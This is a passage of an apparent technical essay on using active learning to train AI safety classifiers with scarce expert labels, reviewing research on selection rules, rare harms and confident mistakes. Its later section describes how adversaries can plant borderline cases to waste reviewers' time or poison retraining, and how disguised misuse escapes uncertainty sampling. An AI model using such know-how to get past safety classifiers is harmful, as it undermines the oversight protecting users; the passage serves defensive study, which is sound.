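Disagreement between models can be just as misleading. Garbled text or a rare mixture of languages may get very different scores because none of the models was trained on anything like it, and an expert's label for it would improve few other decisions. One remedy, density weighting, multiplies a case's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. This also lowers the rank of a new kind of attack that has appeared only once, so a company worried about novel misuse shouldn't weight by density alone.

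Mutual information can also rank cases poorly when the threshold is low. Every score in the table is above 1%, so at that threshold all three models would block all four cases. A fifth case, E, with scores of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.03, would be the only one the models split on, with one blocking it and two allowing it. Yet its mutual information is only 0.009 bits, compared with 0.78 for D. Counting votes at the operating threshold would rank E first.

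### Expected gain

The most direct rule estimates how much a label would improve the system's decisions. Let L be the current expected cost over the whole pool, L₁ the cost after retraining with the case labelled harmful, and L₀ the cost after retraining with it labelled harmless. Then

expected gain = L − [p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₀]

Calculating expected gain takes two retrainings for every candidate, or 20,000 for a pool of 10,000 cases. A company could make a shortlist with a rule that needs less computation, then calculate expected gain only for the shortlisted cases, perhaps with a smaller model. Odd inputs such as garbled text get a low expected gain, because retraining on them should change few other scores.

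A simpler calculation approximates the result without retraining. For case E, the mean score is 1.2%, so blocking has the lower expected cost, at 9.9. If the company knew which model was right, it would allow the request under two of them and block it under the third, at an average cost of 5.6. Knowing which model is right would therefore reduce the expected cost by 4.3. For cases A to D it wouldn't reduce the cost at all, because blocking is the best action under all three models.

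D probably deserves more than zero. Retraining could produce a classifier unlike any of the three, and a "harmless" verdict might bring D and similar requests below 1%. But the calculation does show a weakness in mutual information, which rewards learning about the model even when no decision depends on it. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) notes that BALD doesn't minimise loss on test data. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider it useful but suboptimal when the aim is better predictions.

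### Conflicting and insufficient evidence

A classifier can also score a message at 50% either because it has strong evidence on both sides or because it has hardly any evidence. If it starts from even odds, a message scores 50% when some details multiply the odds of harm by 50 and others divide them by 50, and also when both factors are only 1.1.

One case might combine the name of a dangerous pathogen with a vaccine-trial protocol, while another might only ask what to change in step four. An expert's label for the first could train the classifier on which clue should take priority when the two conflict, but the expert may well answer "cannot tell" for the second.

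In tests on eight public datasets, a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from separate features, usually learned faster from cases with conflicting evidence than from those chosen by ordinary uncertainty sampling, and more slowly from cases with little evidence. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* extends the distinction to neural networks, calling conflict "dissonance" and lack of evidence "vacuity". Its selection method balances the two rather than always preferring conflict.

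That balance seems right for safety classifiers. Evidence here means evidence the classifier can use, and a specialist may be able to use much more. A message full of unfamiliar laboratory jargon might contain almost no evidence for the classifier but be perfectly clear to a virologist, whose label would then help the classifier a great deal. A preference for conflicting clues could also lead experts straight to cases planted by an adversary, since those would probably contain such clues.

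### Choosing a batch

The 50 highest-scoring cases may be 50 versions of one request, so MIT's notes suggest choosing a batch that is both informative and varied. One method, k-centres, chooses cases so that no unlabelled case is far from its nearest labelled one. It measures distance between the model's internal representations of the texts, so paraphrases should be close together.

Arya and colleagues start with the cases the classifier is least confident about, group them into clusters and keep those farthest from the cluster centres. In their image experiments, this consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with. But cases far from every centre can also be the strangest in the pool, and chatbot traffic contains more junk than a tidy image benchmark, so for text it may be safer to take one or two typical cases from each cluster.

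BatchBALD calculates the mutual information for a whole batch at once. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) gives the formula as

I(y₁, …, y_b ; ω)

where y₁ to y_b are the labels in the batch and ω stands for the model's parameters. The effect is easy to see with two identical copies of case D. Adding their separate scores would give 1.57 bits, but their joint mutual information is only 0.88, so the second copy adds 0.09. Pairing D with B gives 0.96, which means B adds 0.17. BatchBALD would therefore choose B over the second copy, although B has a much lower score than D when each is considered alone.

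### What theory promises

The case for active learning is strongest in a simple example. Suppose harm depended only on how much technical detail a user requested, and experts judged everything above one point on that scale harmful and everything below it safe. If experts label random cases, the gap between the labeled cases on either side of that point is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so reaching an error of 1% takes about 100 labels. With active learning, an expert labels a case at the midpoint, the algorithm discards the half of the scale that can't contain the point, and the process repeats. Seven labels are then enough, because seven halvings divide the scale into 128 parts.

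According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), reaching a target error of ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε labels when examples are chosen at random and log(1/ε) with active learning. Reducing the error to 0.1% would take about 1,000 random labels but only 10 with active learning. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) proved for a broad range of classifiers that, if the labels are clean, any method using random labels has an active counterpart that eventually needs fewer.

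Noisy labels undermine the search because a single wrong one can discard the half of the scale that contains the answer. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) explains the difference between clean and noisy labels using the disagreement region, the set of cases on which the classifiers still under consideration disagree. A clean label from that region always rules out at least one of those classifiers, but a noisy label may not.

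Having several experts label each case reduces errors but takes more labels. If each expert is wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the others, a majority of nine is right about 95% of the time. Seven halvings would then take 63 labels instead of 7, and there would still be a roughly 30% chance that at least one majority was wrong. Experts may be closer to evenly split on cases near the policy boundary, so reaching the same accuracy there would take even more labels.

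Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, note that when labels are noisy, some problems allow exponential savings and others almost none. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that, with no assumptions about the labels, active learning can't in general do much better than random choice. Yet Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that the best active method always has a smaller leading term in the number of labels it needs than random choice does. The size of that advantage depends on the lowest error any classifier of the chosen type could achieve. The saving can be large if that error is low, but it shrinks to a modest constant factor if the error is high because experts often disagree.

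These guarantees are for specially designed algorithms, and most companies would use something simpler. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) explains that the best active method can't be worse than random choice because an active method can include choosing at random. Uncertainty sampling doesn't choose at random after the seed set is finished, so it can do worse.

For uncertainty sampling itself, the most useful estimate comes from Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*. They studied logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, and compared how many labels random choice and uncertainty sampling needed to reach the same error. Under certain conditions, including accurate probabilities and a large labelling budget, the ratio lies between

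1 / (4 × error) and 1 / (2 × error)

where the error is the one that remains with unlimited labels. At 5% error, uncertainty sampling saves a factor of 5 to 10. At 25%, it saves a factor of 1 to 2, which might be nothing. On 21 real datasets, with up to 1,000 labels each, they found a saving of at least threefold whenever the final error was below 10%.

For the earlier pair of experts who agreed on 75 of 100 cases, the lowest possible average error was 12.5%, so the formula gives a saving of 2 to 4 times. Applying the formula to all traffic would be a mistake, because the error there is tiny mainly because harm is rare. If one message in 2,000 were harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would have an error of only 0.05%, and the formula would give a saving of 500 to 1,000 times even though the classifier was useless.

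Another response to noise is to stop trying to learn cases whose true label is close to 50–50. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the classifier abstain on these cases. This avoids active learning's usual tendency to select noisy cases, and it restores the exponential reduction in the number of labels needed. In a safety system, abstaining could mean escalating the case, which moves the work from training to live review.

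### When random choice wins

Mussmann and Liang had at least ten times as many labels as features, but a company training a classifier on a language model's internal representations may have thousands of features and only a few hundred expert labels. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) proved that with fewer labels than features, logistic regression can do worse when trained on cases near the boundary than on cases chosen at random. The proof assumes clean labels, and it holds even when the algorithm knows the true boundary and picks the cases closest to it.

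A classifier trained on only a few labeled cases can learn a badly tilted boundary if those cases lie right beside the true one. Such cases hardly differ in the feature that determines the verdict but differ a great deal in thousands of irrelevant features, so the classifier can separate them using the irrelevant ones. Random cases include obvious examples from both sides, so they show more clearly which feature matters.

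Țifrea and colleagues then tested 15 datasets from fields such as finance, ecology and chemistry, starting with six labelled cases and repeating the comparison up to 100 times. Random choice usually did better at small budgets, and uncertainty sampling overtook it on most datasets as labels accumulated. A larger random seed set reduced random choice's advantage. So did removing the quarter or half of the pool closest to the true boundary, but a company can't do that because it doesn't know where the boundary is. Removing cases near the classifier's own estimated boundary didn't help. Mixing in some random choices didn't fully solve the problem either, since pure random choice still did better at many budgets.

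This complicates the plan to have experts label cases near the policy boundary. Boundary cases are good for testing whether a rule is clear and for measuring the classifier's performance where mistakes are likely, but they can make a poor training set on their own. The tests excluded most text datasets, and a modern language model's representations may already separate harmful from harmless requests well enough to avoid the problem. Still, with 300 labels, using nearly all of them on boundary cases would be risky.

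Active learning can also fail when the pool contains cases the model can't learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight active learning methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The methods generally failed to beat random choice and sometimes did worse. The models couldn't learn between 25% and 30% of the examples. Some required reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts, and others had several correct answers.

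Every type of rule tended to pick these examples because the models had low confidence in them, committee members disagreed about them, and they differed enough from the labelled data for the diversity methods to select them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly such examples, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing only 10% helped much less. However, they identified these examples by training on the whole labelled pool, which a company can't do before buying the labels.

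Safety data has similar cases, such as cyber requests whose correct label depends on authorisation the text doesn't mention. The cap suggested earlier for disputed kinds of request would help here too, but it shouldn't be zero, because a later model might be able to learn some of these cases.

### Recent evidence

Recent results suggest that selection rules still help, though often by less than theory might predict. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) compared several rules with random choice, which finished with 61.9% accuracy. BALD reached 62.8%, least confidence and margin both reached 63.4%, and k-centres-style selection reached 64.0%. BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, did best at 64.6%. It was also about as accurate halfway through the process as random choice was three-quarters of the way through, so it needed about a third fewer labels to reach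 that accuracy, which would be a useful saving if the labels came from virologists.

*iSAGE* (de Carvalho, de Carvalho Júnior and colleagues, 2026), a study of aerial images, is less encouraging. People who looked for the model's confident mistakes and labelled those did better than four automatic strategies, one of them based on entropy, by 7.4 to 14.5 points. A rule that uses only the model's output can't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark in which many uncertainty-based methods barely beat random choice. But searching for mistakes by hand is harder for a text safety classifier, because a person can spot a mislabelled car at a glance but has to read a great deal of harmless text to find a missed weapons request.

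Researchers have also adapted the rules to language models. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) uses uncertainty sampling to choose which texts a large model should label when training a smaller classifier. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines the risks of using language models as annotators, considers several ways to choose texts for human labelling. One is to select the texts for which the model reports the lowest confidence. Another is to sample texts in proportion to their predicted error, with 10% of the choice uniformly random. Both are easy to apply to a safety classifier, but the evidence from image and tabular data doesn't establish how many expert labels they would save.

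A company can test scoring rules without new expert labels by simulating the process on cases it has already labelled. It hides the labels, uses each rule to choose 300 cases, reveals only those labels and compares the resulting classifiers on a random test set at the real operating threshold. It should repeat this with different seed sets, since chance can decide the result of a single comparison this small. If no rule clearly beats random choice, the company has little reason to expect one to do so with new expert labels.

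## Finding rare harms and confident mistakes

The cold-start problem is that selecting messages by classifier score only works if the classifier can already partly detect harm, but labelling messages at random yields hardly any harmful examples to train it on. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, experts labelling 300 random messages a week would need nearly four years to find 30 harmful ones.

### Why uncertain cases are mostly harmless

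Suppose a company trains a weak classifier on a few known examples and runs it on a million messages, 500 of them harmful. The classifier is unsure about 10% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. The uncertain group then contains 50 harmful messages and 9,995 harmless ones, so experts who label 300 messages from this group will find one or two harmful ones. If the classifier scores another 300 harmful messages as clearly safe, the labeling budget will run out long before uncertainty sampling reaches them, because it selects the uncertain messages first.

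Attenberg and Provost (2009) observed both problems in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*. When they made one class of web page as rare as one in 10,000, neither random sampling nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single example in 10,000 labels. On a set of newsgroup posts where the class was more common, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stalled. The classifier was sure that whole groups of positive posts were negative, so uncertainty sampling reached them only after exhausting the less certain posts.

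### OpenAI's moderation system

OpenAI faced a cold start when it built the moderation classifier that Markov and colleagues describe. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. For categories without suitable public data, the team had GPT-3 write examples from templates and trained the first version on those. In each later round, the team scored a large random sample of traffic and chose some cases to label at random, some from those above a score threshold, and some from those scored closest to 50%.

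The team tested this mix by running the same training procedure twice, once with the mix and once with random choice alone. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 labelled samples of real traffic in each of three rounds. In every category, the mix found at least ten times as much undesired content as random choice did. The biggest difference, 22-fold, was for hateful threats, which made up 0.67% of the samples the mix chose and 0.03% of the random ones.

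The 22-fold figure is uncertain because it rests on very few examples. If the percentages cover all three rounds, random sampling found about two harmful samples (0.03% of 6,000), and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio to roughly 13 or 40. The 17-fold difference for sexual content rests on about 90 harmful samples from random sampling, so there is little doubt that the mix found far more.

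Markov and colleagues also report that active learning improved performance up to tenfold in rare categories. They compared the classifiers from the two runs on the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall. The validation set had about 5,500 samples of real traffic. A random set of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats, so the results for the rarest categories either depend on very few cases or come from a set with extra harmful ones. The experiment doesn't show how much each of the three ways of choosing samples contributed. Much of the extra harmful content that active learning found may have come from just labelling high-scoring cases.

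### Finding more harm of the same kind

A method can find many harmful cases and still miss whole kinds of harm. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a small language model to detect hateful comments about religious groups, which made up 1.34% of their data. The seed set included 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, to imitate a keyword search that finds only the most common kind. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments to label. They repeated the experiment 25 times.

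| Method | Hateful comments it added | Share caught, about Muslims | Share caught, about other religions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 12 (expected) | 49% | 17% |
| Least confidence | 69 | 10% | 2% |
| Discriminative active learning | 101 | 53% | 55% |

Least confidence, a form of uncertainty sampling, found nearly six times as many hateful comments as random choice would, yet it produced a much worse classifier. Silcock and Löwe attribute this to the classifier rating hateful comments about other religions as harmless with high confidence, so the method rarely selected them. That can't fully explain the result, because least confidence still added about 27 such comments, compared with perhaps 8 for random choice, and its classifier caught only 5% of hateful comments even when the seed set covered every religion. The 931 harmless comments it chose may have looked so much like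 hate speech that the classifier learned to flag almost nothing. Either way, the number of harmful cases found, which OpenAI's 22-fold figure measures, is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting classifier.

Discriminative active learning trains a second model to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones, then picks the cases that look least like those experts have already labelled, regardless of their harm score. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 were about the religions missing from the seed set.

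Discriminative active learning isn't a complete solution. More than four in five of the comments that any of the classifiers flagged were false alarms. On an easier task, sorting news articles by topic, almost every method recovered the missing group. Discriminative active learning also had a lower F1 there than least confidence, 0.63 against 0.73. A k-centres method, which also looks for unfamiliar cases, did no better than random choice at recovering the missing religions, and the experiments don't show why.

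### Google's study of expert labels

The most striking claim about saving expert labels comes from Google's advertising team. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method for detecting ads that break a policy, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of real traffic:

1. A language model reads a description of the violation and labels a large set of ads.
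2. The method groups the ads labelled clickbait into clusters, and does the same separately for the ads labelled benign.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, it finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels.
4. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, the method gives priority to pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
5. Some of the expert labels go into fine-tuning the model, and the rest measure how well it agrees with the experts.
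6. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

If the model gives two nearly identical ads opposite labels, its decision boundary runs between them, and there is a good chance that one label is wrong.

The study compared models fine-tuned on these expert labels with models fine-tuned on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The expert sets had about 250 training examples for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the simpler one. All the results measure agreement with the experts, using Cohen's kappa.

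| Task | Model size | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a great deal. The smaller one barely changed, but it needed only a few hundred expert labels to match the results of 100,000 crowd labels. No model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other.

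The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production systems, for which the post gives no detailed results. In the experiments, the reduction was about 220- to 400-fold. Experts also labelled 150 to 250 evaluation cases per task. If two experts judged every case, the total was roughly 800 verdicts for the harder task and 1,300 for the simpler one.

### How much did the selection contribute?

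We can't tell from Google's study how much of the gain came from the choice of cases, because the two training sets differed in other ways too. Experts replaced crowd workers, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of violations also rose from about 5% to about 40%. Better labels or a better balance might explain most of the gain.

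| | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Google's baseline | Not tested |
| Cases chosen by the method | Not tested | Google's new method |

A useful comparison would have experts label 200 ads drawn at random from those the language model called clickbait and 200 from those it called benign. If a model trained on those labels did as well, the clustering and pairing would have added nothing. Drawing all 400 ads at random from traffic wouldn't be useful, since fewer than four would be clickbait.

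Google also tested every model on the cases its method had selected for being confusing. The expert-trained models had learned from similar cases, while the crowd-trained ones had learned mostly from ordinary ads. On real traffic the gap between them might be smaller or even reversed, because a model trained on 40% violations could flag far too many ads when the true rate is below 1%. The crowd workers might also agree with the experts more often on ordinary ads.

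The method can also miss whole families of clickbait. If the language model labels every ad in a family as benign, none of them resembles an ad labelled clickbait, so the experts never see them. Krause and Chang note that the initial model finds only a small share of the true violations, so there could be many such families.

They also say that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, although the larger model improved on the harder task, where kappa was 0.78. OpenAI's clinicians probably agreed less than that about mental health responses, so the method might do worse for a self-harm classifier.

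An older study, *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024), does compare its method with random choice. It trained small classifiers to sort Reddit posts into categories such as self-harm, medical advice and emergencies. People labelled 100 extra posts, chosen either at random or by taking the post the classifier was least sure about from each cluster. The clustered choice did 0.1% to 6.5% better, depending on the model. It also found more emergencies, the rarest category, but only about five posts compared with two for random choice. These gains are far smaller than Google's, which is consistent with label quality having caused much of Google's gain, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

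Newer methods use a large model's knowledge to help choose which cases experts label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, combine a large model's predictions with a small classifier's to choose cases when some classes are rare. They report savings of more than 50% over the best existing method, but text benefited much less than images. With 10% of the pool labeled, their method classified the pool less well than the best alternative in four of five text comparisons. A safety team usually has labels for far less than 10%. The method also trains the small classifier on the large model's own labels wherever the combined prediction is confident. If a confident prediction is wrong about a kind of harm, the error enters the training data without an expert seeing it.

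### Confident mistakes

A confident mistake is a case that a classifier gets wrong while being almost certain it is right. Good overall performance doesn't rule these out. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that safety classifiers made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking harmful text above harmless text. LLaDA-Guard, which they built themselves, ranked slightly less well but made substantially fewer of these confident errors.

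Sometimes a model's confidence gives no information about its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that a model was right on 76.8% of 306 safety examples, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibrating the scores didn't help. Most recalibration changes the scores without changing their order, so a mistake ranked among the model's most confident answers stays there.

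Finding these mistakes therefore requires information from outside the classifier, such as a person's knowledge, a different model or a random sample.

### Searching for examples

Experts can search for harmful cases themselves instead of labelling what an algorithm sends them. Attenberg and Provost compared the two approaches on six sets of texts and found that search improved the classifier much faster per example. In the newsgroup data, each search had to cost about eight times as much as a label before uncertainty sampling was equally good value. In practice, they could find several hundred web pages of a rare class, each for about twice the cost of labelling a page. They published a version of the work as *Why label when you can search?* (2010).

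Search can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose harmful requests occupy a band covering 1/2,000 of a scale. Finding the band by labelling random points takes about 2,000 labels on average. Once an expert supplies one point inside it, repeated halving can locate each edge to within 1/20,000 of the scale in about 15 labels, or 30 in all. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) proved that adding search to labelling can reduce the work exponentially on some problems.

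However, Attenberg and Provost only simulated search, by drawing at random from positive examples they already had. That gives every kind of harm a fair chance of being found, whereas a real searcher finds what they think to look for. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception. Articles that use the seemingly precise term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. A virologist who searches for the names of well-known pathogens will likewise miss requests that don't name one.

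Software can extend a search beyond exact words. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) at Google started with a small set of ads that people had labelled offensive, linked ads with similar images and landing pages, and spread the label along the links. People then labelled several thousand of the cases found this way. The finished system cut the number of offensive ads shown alongside searches by more than 80%, as judged by another model. The study doesn't measure how much of that reduction came from the similarity search. By design, that search finds only harm that resembles known examples.

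Search probably works best at the start. Attenberg and Provost searched until further searches barely improved the classifier, then switched to uncertainty sampling, which worked better than either method alone. *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* explains that choosing cases by searching can improve a classifier but bias estimates of its performance, so the test set should still be a random sample.

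### Asking people to find or write the mistakes

A more direct approach is to pay people to find cases the classifier gets wrong. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) asked online workers to find web pages that classifiers for hate speech and adult content would mislabel. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, with the highest payment for mistakes the classifier made with high confidence.

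The hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly across its scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled benign with complete confidence, while the errors in the sample were mostly near misses.

The payments had to be designed carefully because workers at first submitted harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, which were much easier to find. Attenberg and colleagues then made missed hate speech a separate task. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* suggests guiding people more by showing them a readable rule that approximates the classifier's confident predictions and challenging them to find exceptions. If the rule were that messages about exam stress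 are safe, a psychiatrist could look for such messages from students in real danger.

Experts can also write new examples, which is useful when a harm is too rare to find in traffic or when privacy rules prevent them from reading it. Writing them takes a lot of specialist time, and for weapons it also creates dangerous text that the company has to protect. The examples may also differ from real messages. When OpenAI's team added 69,000 synthetic examples to its public training data, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.417 to 0.551 for hateful content but only from 0.063 to 0.086 for self-harm. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised the self-harm figure to 0.621. This shows how much real traffic can add, but it isn't a fair test of what a psychiatrist could write, because the synthetic examples were mostly meant to fix mistakes about hateful content.

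### Checking against a different model

A second model can check far more decisions than a panel of experts can. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a text and a safety classifier's decision about it, and asked whether the decision was correct. They tested three classifiers on 13 datasets, guiding GPT-5.4 only with examples from datasets other than the one being tested. GPT-5.4 caught 57% to 73% of the wrong decisions, and 54% to 75% of its objections were right. It raised the weakest classifier's accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 14 points for the other two.

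The classifiers in that test were wrong 31% to 42% of the time, which makes mistakes much easier to find than in real traffic. In the earlier example of a million messages, the classifier missed 25 harmful messages among 989,530 unflagged ones. Suppose a checker catches 70% of those misses and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as harmful. Experts would receive about 17 real misses and 9,900 false alarms, or one miss in every 570 cases. They would find misses about 70 times as often as by reading unflagged messages at random, but at 300 labels a week, each miss would still take about two weeks to find. Ranking the disagreements might help, for example by starting with messages that the checker rates as almost certainly harmful and the classifier rates as almost certainly safe.

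A checker also misses harm that both models overlook, and Faulkner and colleagues found failures that several checkers shared. Using a different type of model might reduce the overlap. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues used different architectures for their evaluation model and the model that labelled their training data.

### Following up reports

When a user complains or an outside researcher reports a failure, experts don't have to find it themselves. Attenberg and Provost mention an advertiser who complained about the pages where her ad had appeared, and those pages became labelled training data. An expert only needs to confirm the report and look for similar cases, so one good report can reveal many related mistakes.

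A company learns more from reports about false blocks than about misses. A nurse who can't get an answer about a drug overdose has a reason to complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon doesn't. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a bank usually learns about credit card fraud it missed because the customer notices the charge, while a missed page of hate speech may never be found. For self-harm, relatives or clinicians may report a missed warning sign, but often too late to help that person. Sorting reports also takes staff time, and the people who complain most aren't necessarily the ones the classifier fails most often.

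### Random audits

In a random audit, every message has the same chance of expert review, whatever its score, so experts can find a kind of harm that no searcher thought of and that every model scored as safe. When the harm is rare, however, they must read many messages to find one miss. Attenberg and colleagues estimated that if hate speech makes up 0.1% of pages and the classifier catches 95% of it, people would have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one miss. In the example of a million messages, experts would read about 39,600 unflagged messages per miss, which would take two and a half years at 300 labels a week.

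An audit's chance of discovering a problem depends on how common the problem is. If a failure affects a share s of the messages, the chance that n random cases include at least one example is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A random audit of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of messages, but only a 3% chance of including one that affects one message in 10,000. Small random audits are therefore a poor way to find missed weapons requests. They can still reveal common problems, such as a frequent type of message in another language that the classifier scores badly.

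False blocks are much easier to find. In the same example, about 95 of every 100 flagged messages are harmless, so experts who review a random sample of 100 flags will have plenty of mistakes to sort by topic. If 30 of those mistakes are ordinary questions about medication, the company has found a problem worth fixing.

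## Ambiguous cases planted by adversaries

Selection rules and searches draw from a pool of cases, and anyone can add to a public chatbot's pool by sending messages, so an adversary can influence which cases experts see without breaking into the company's systems. Uncertainty sampling makes this easier because it predictably sends cases that look borderline to experts. Still, giving up active learning is unattractive. In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) point out that attempts to evade and confuse classifiers never stop, so security teams constantly need new labels. They also warn that active learning adds vulnerabilities and makes some existing ones worse.

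### Four kinds of adversarial case

An adversary's messages can cost a company expert time, classifier accuracy or both. Four kinds of case call for different responses.

| Kind of case | What the adversary wants | Usual score | Is an expert label worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised misuse | A useful answer to a harmful request | Often near the threshold | Yes |
| Filler | To waste reviewers' time | Near the threshold | A few, to recognise the pattern |
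| Bait | A worse classifier after retraining | Near the threshold | Yes, if the company checks it before training on it |
| Unnoticed misuse | A useful answer to a harmful request | Clearly safe | Yes, but uncertainty sampling never selects it |

Only filler and bait are planted cases in the strict sense, because their authors want them to look borderline, whereas someone disguising a request would rather it looked harmless.

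A company can't simply discard everything that looks adversarial, because some misuse is disguised as legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These actors exploit a real ambiguity, since legitimate research can also look dangerous. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A similar request would fall very near the policy boundary, so a toxicologist's decision about whether it is drug research is useful training data whoever wrote it.

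Ambiguous cases planted as filler take up experts' time, so the experts never reach some of the real borderline cases a safety classifier needs labeled. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an attacker who wants only to raise a system's uncertainty, whether or not its predictions are right. In its example, the operator of a medical system has to do needless extra work evaluating tumour diagnoses. Filler can also fill the queue for live review.

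Planted cases affect the classifier only after experts have labelled them and the company has trained on them. Even correctly labelled cases can make a classifier worse if the set is unrepresentative. Țifrea and colleagues found this with cases close to the true boundary, in a setting with no adversary.

Unnoticed misuse is probably the most dangerous of the four, and uncertainty-based batches never include it. Classifiers' scores may also be least reliable on adversarial messages. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine safety classifiers built on language models and found that they tended to be overconfident. On prompts designed to get past safeguards, one classifier had an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34.9 percentage points. In September 2026, Lek and colleagues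 found that newer classifiers still make confident errors, but the counts include harmless text flagged as harmful, so they don't measure how much misuse receives a safe score.

### Experiments with planted cases

*Adversarial Active Learning* included a demonstration in which planted cases damaged a classifier. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) criticised this demonstration mainly because the attacker knew the true distribution of the data, which even a classifier's builders never know, and because the attack seemed to depend on the labeller making mistakes. (The two papers have different lead authors, both named Miller.)

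Their experiments dropped both assumptions. The attacker still knew as much as the learner, including the labels so far, the contents of the pool and the current boundary. Each experiment used a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, and averaged results over ten trials. Training started with ten labelled cases and 190 more in the pool. In every round, the attacker added one planted case, the learner chose one case to label, and the classifier retrained. The original cases were all labelled correctly, and an automatic labeller applied a fixed rule to the planted ones.

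The first task was to separate two overlapping clouds of artificial points on a plane, where the best boundary was a vertical line between them. Under uncertainty sampling, planted cases tilted the classifier's boundary and lowered its accuracy for about the first 15 labels, but the classifier then recovered. Once its boundary was nearly right, further planted cases may have helped refine it.

On the second task, telling handwritten 5s from 6s, the delay was much longer. Each image had 784 pixels, so the classifier started with far more features than labels. Țifrea and colleagues found that boundary cases are poor training data in that situation, which may explain part of the difference.

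The digit task also shows why a company shouldn't choose a selection rule only by how well it does on clean data:

| Selection rule | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Best | Worst |
| Random choice | Poor | Good |
| Expected utility | Fast start, worse final boundary | Fast start, worse final boundary |
| Uncertainty sampling mixed with expected utility | Little loss | Good |

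Expected utility resembles the expected-gain rule described earlier. Used alone, it chose too many cases from one class. In the mixed strategy, the learner used expected utility for between a quarter and three-quarters of its choices. All the mixtures did about equally well without an attack, but under attack, results improved as the share of expected utility rose.

This supports mixing selection rules, but expected utility happened to be well suited to resisting this attack, and the attacker didn't adapt to the mixture. Miller, Hu and colleagues also suggest mixing uncertainty sampling with random choice, which takes much less computation, but they describe results only for mixtures that use expected utility. Some planted digits also looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. A classifier trained on the whole dataset labeled them, but a person might well have refused to.

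In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found on three image datasets that an adversary could exploit uncertainty-based selection to make a classifier fail on demand, even though every label was correct.

### From images to conversations

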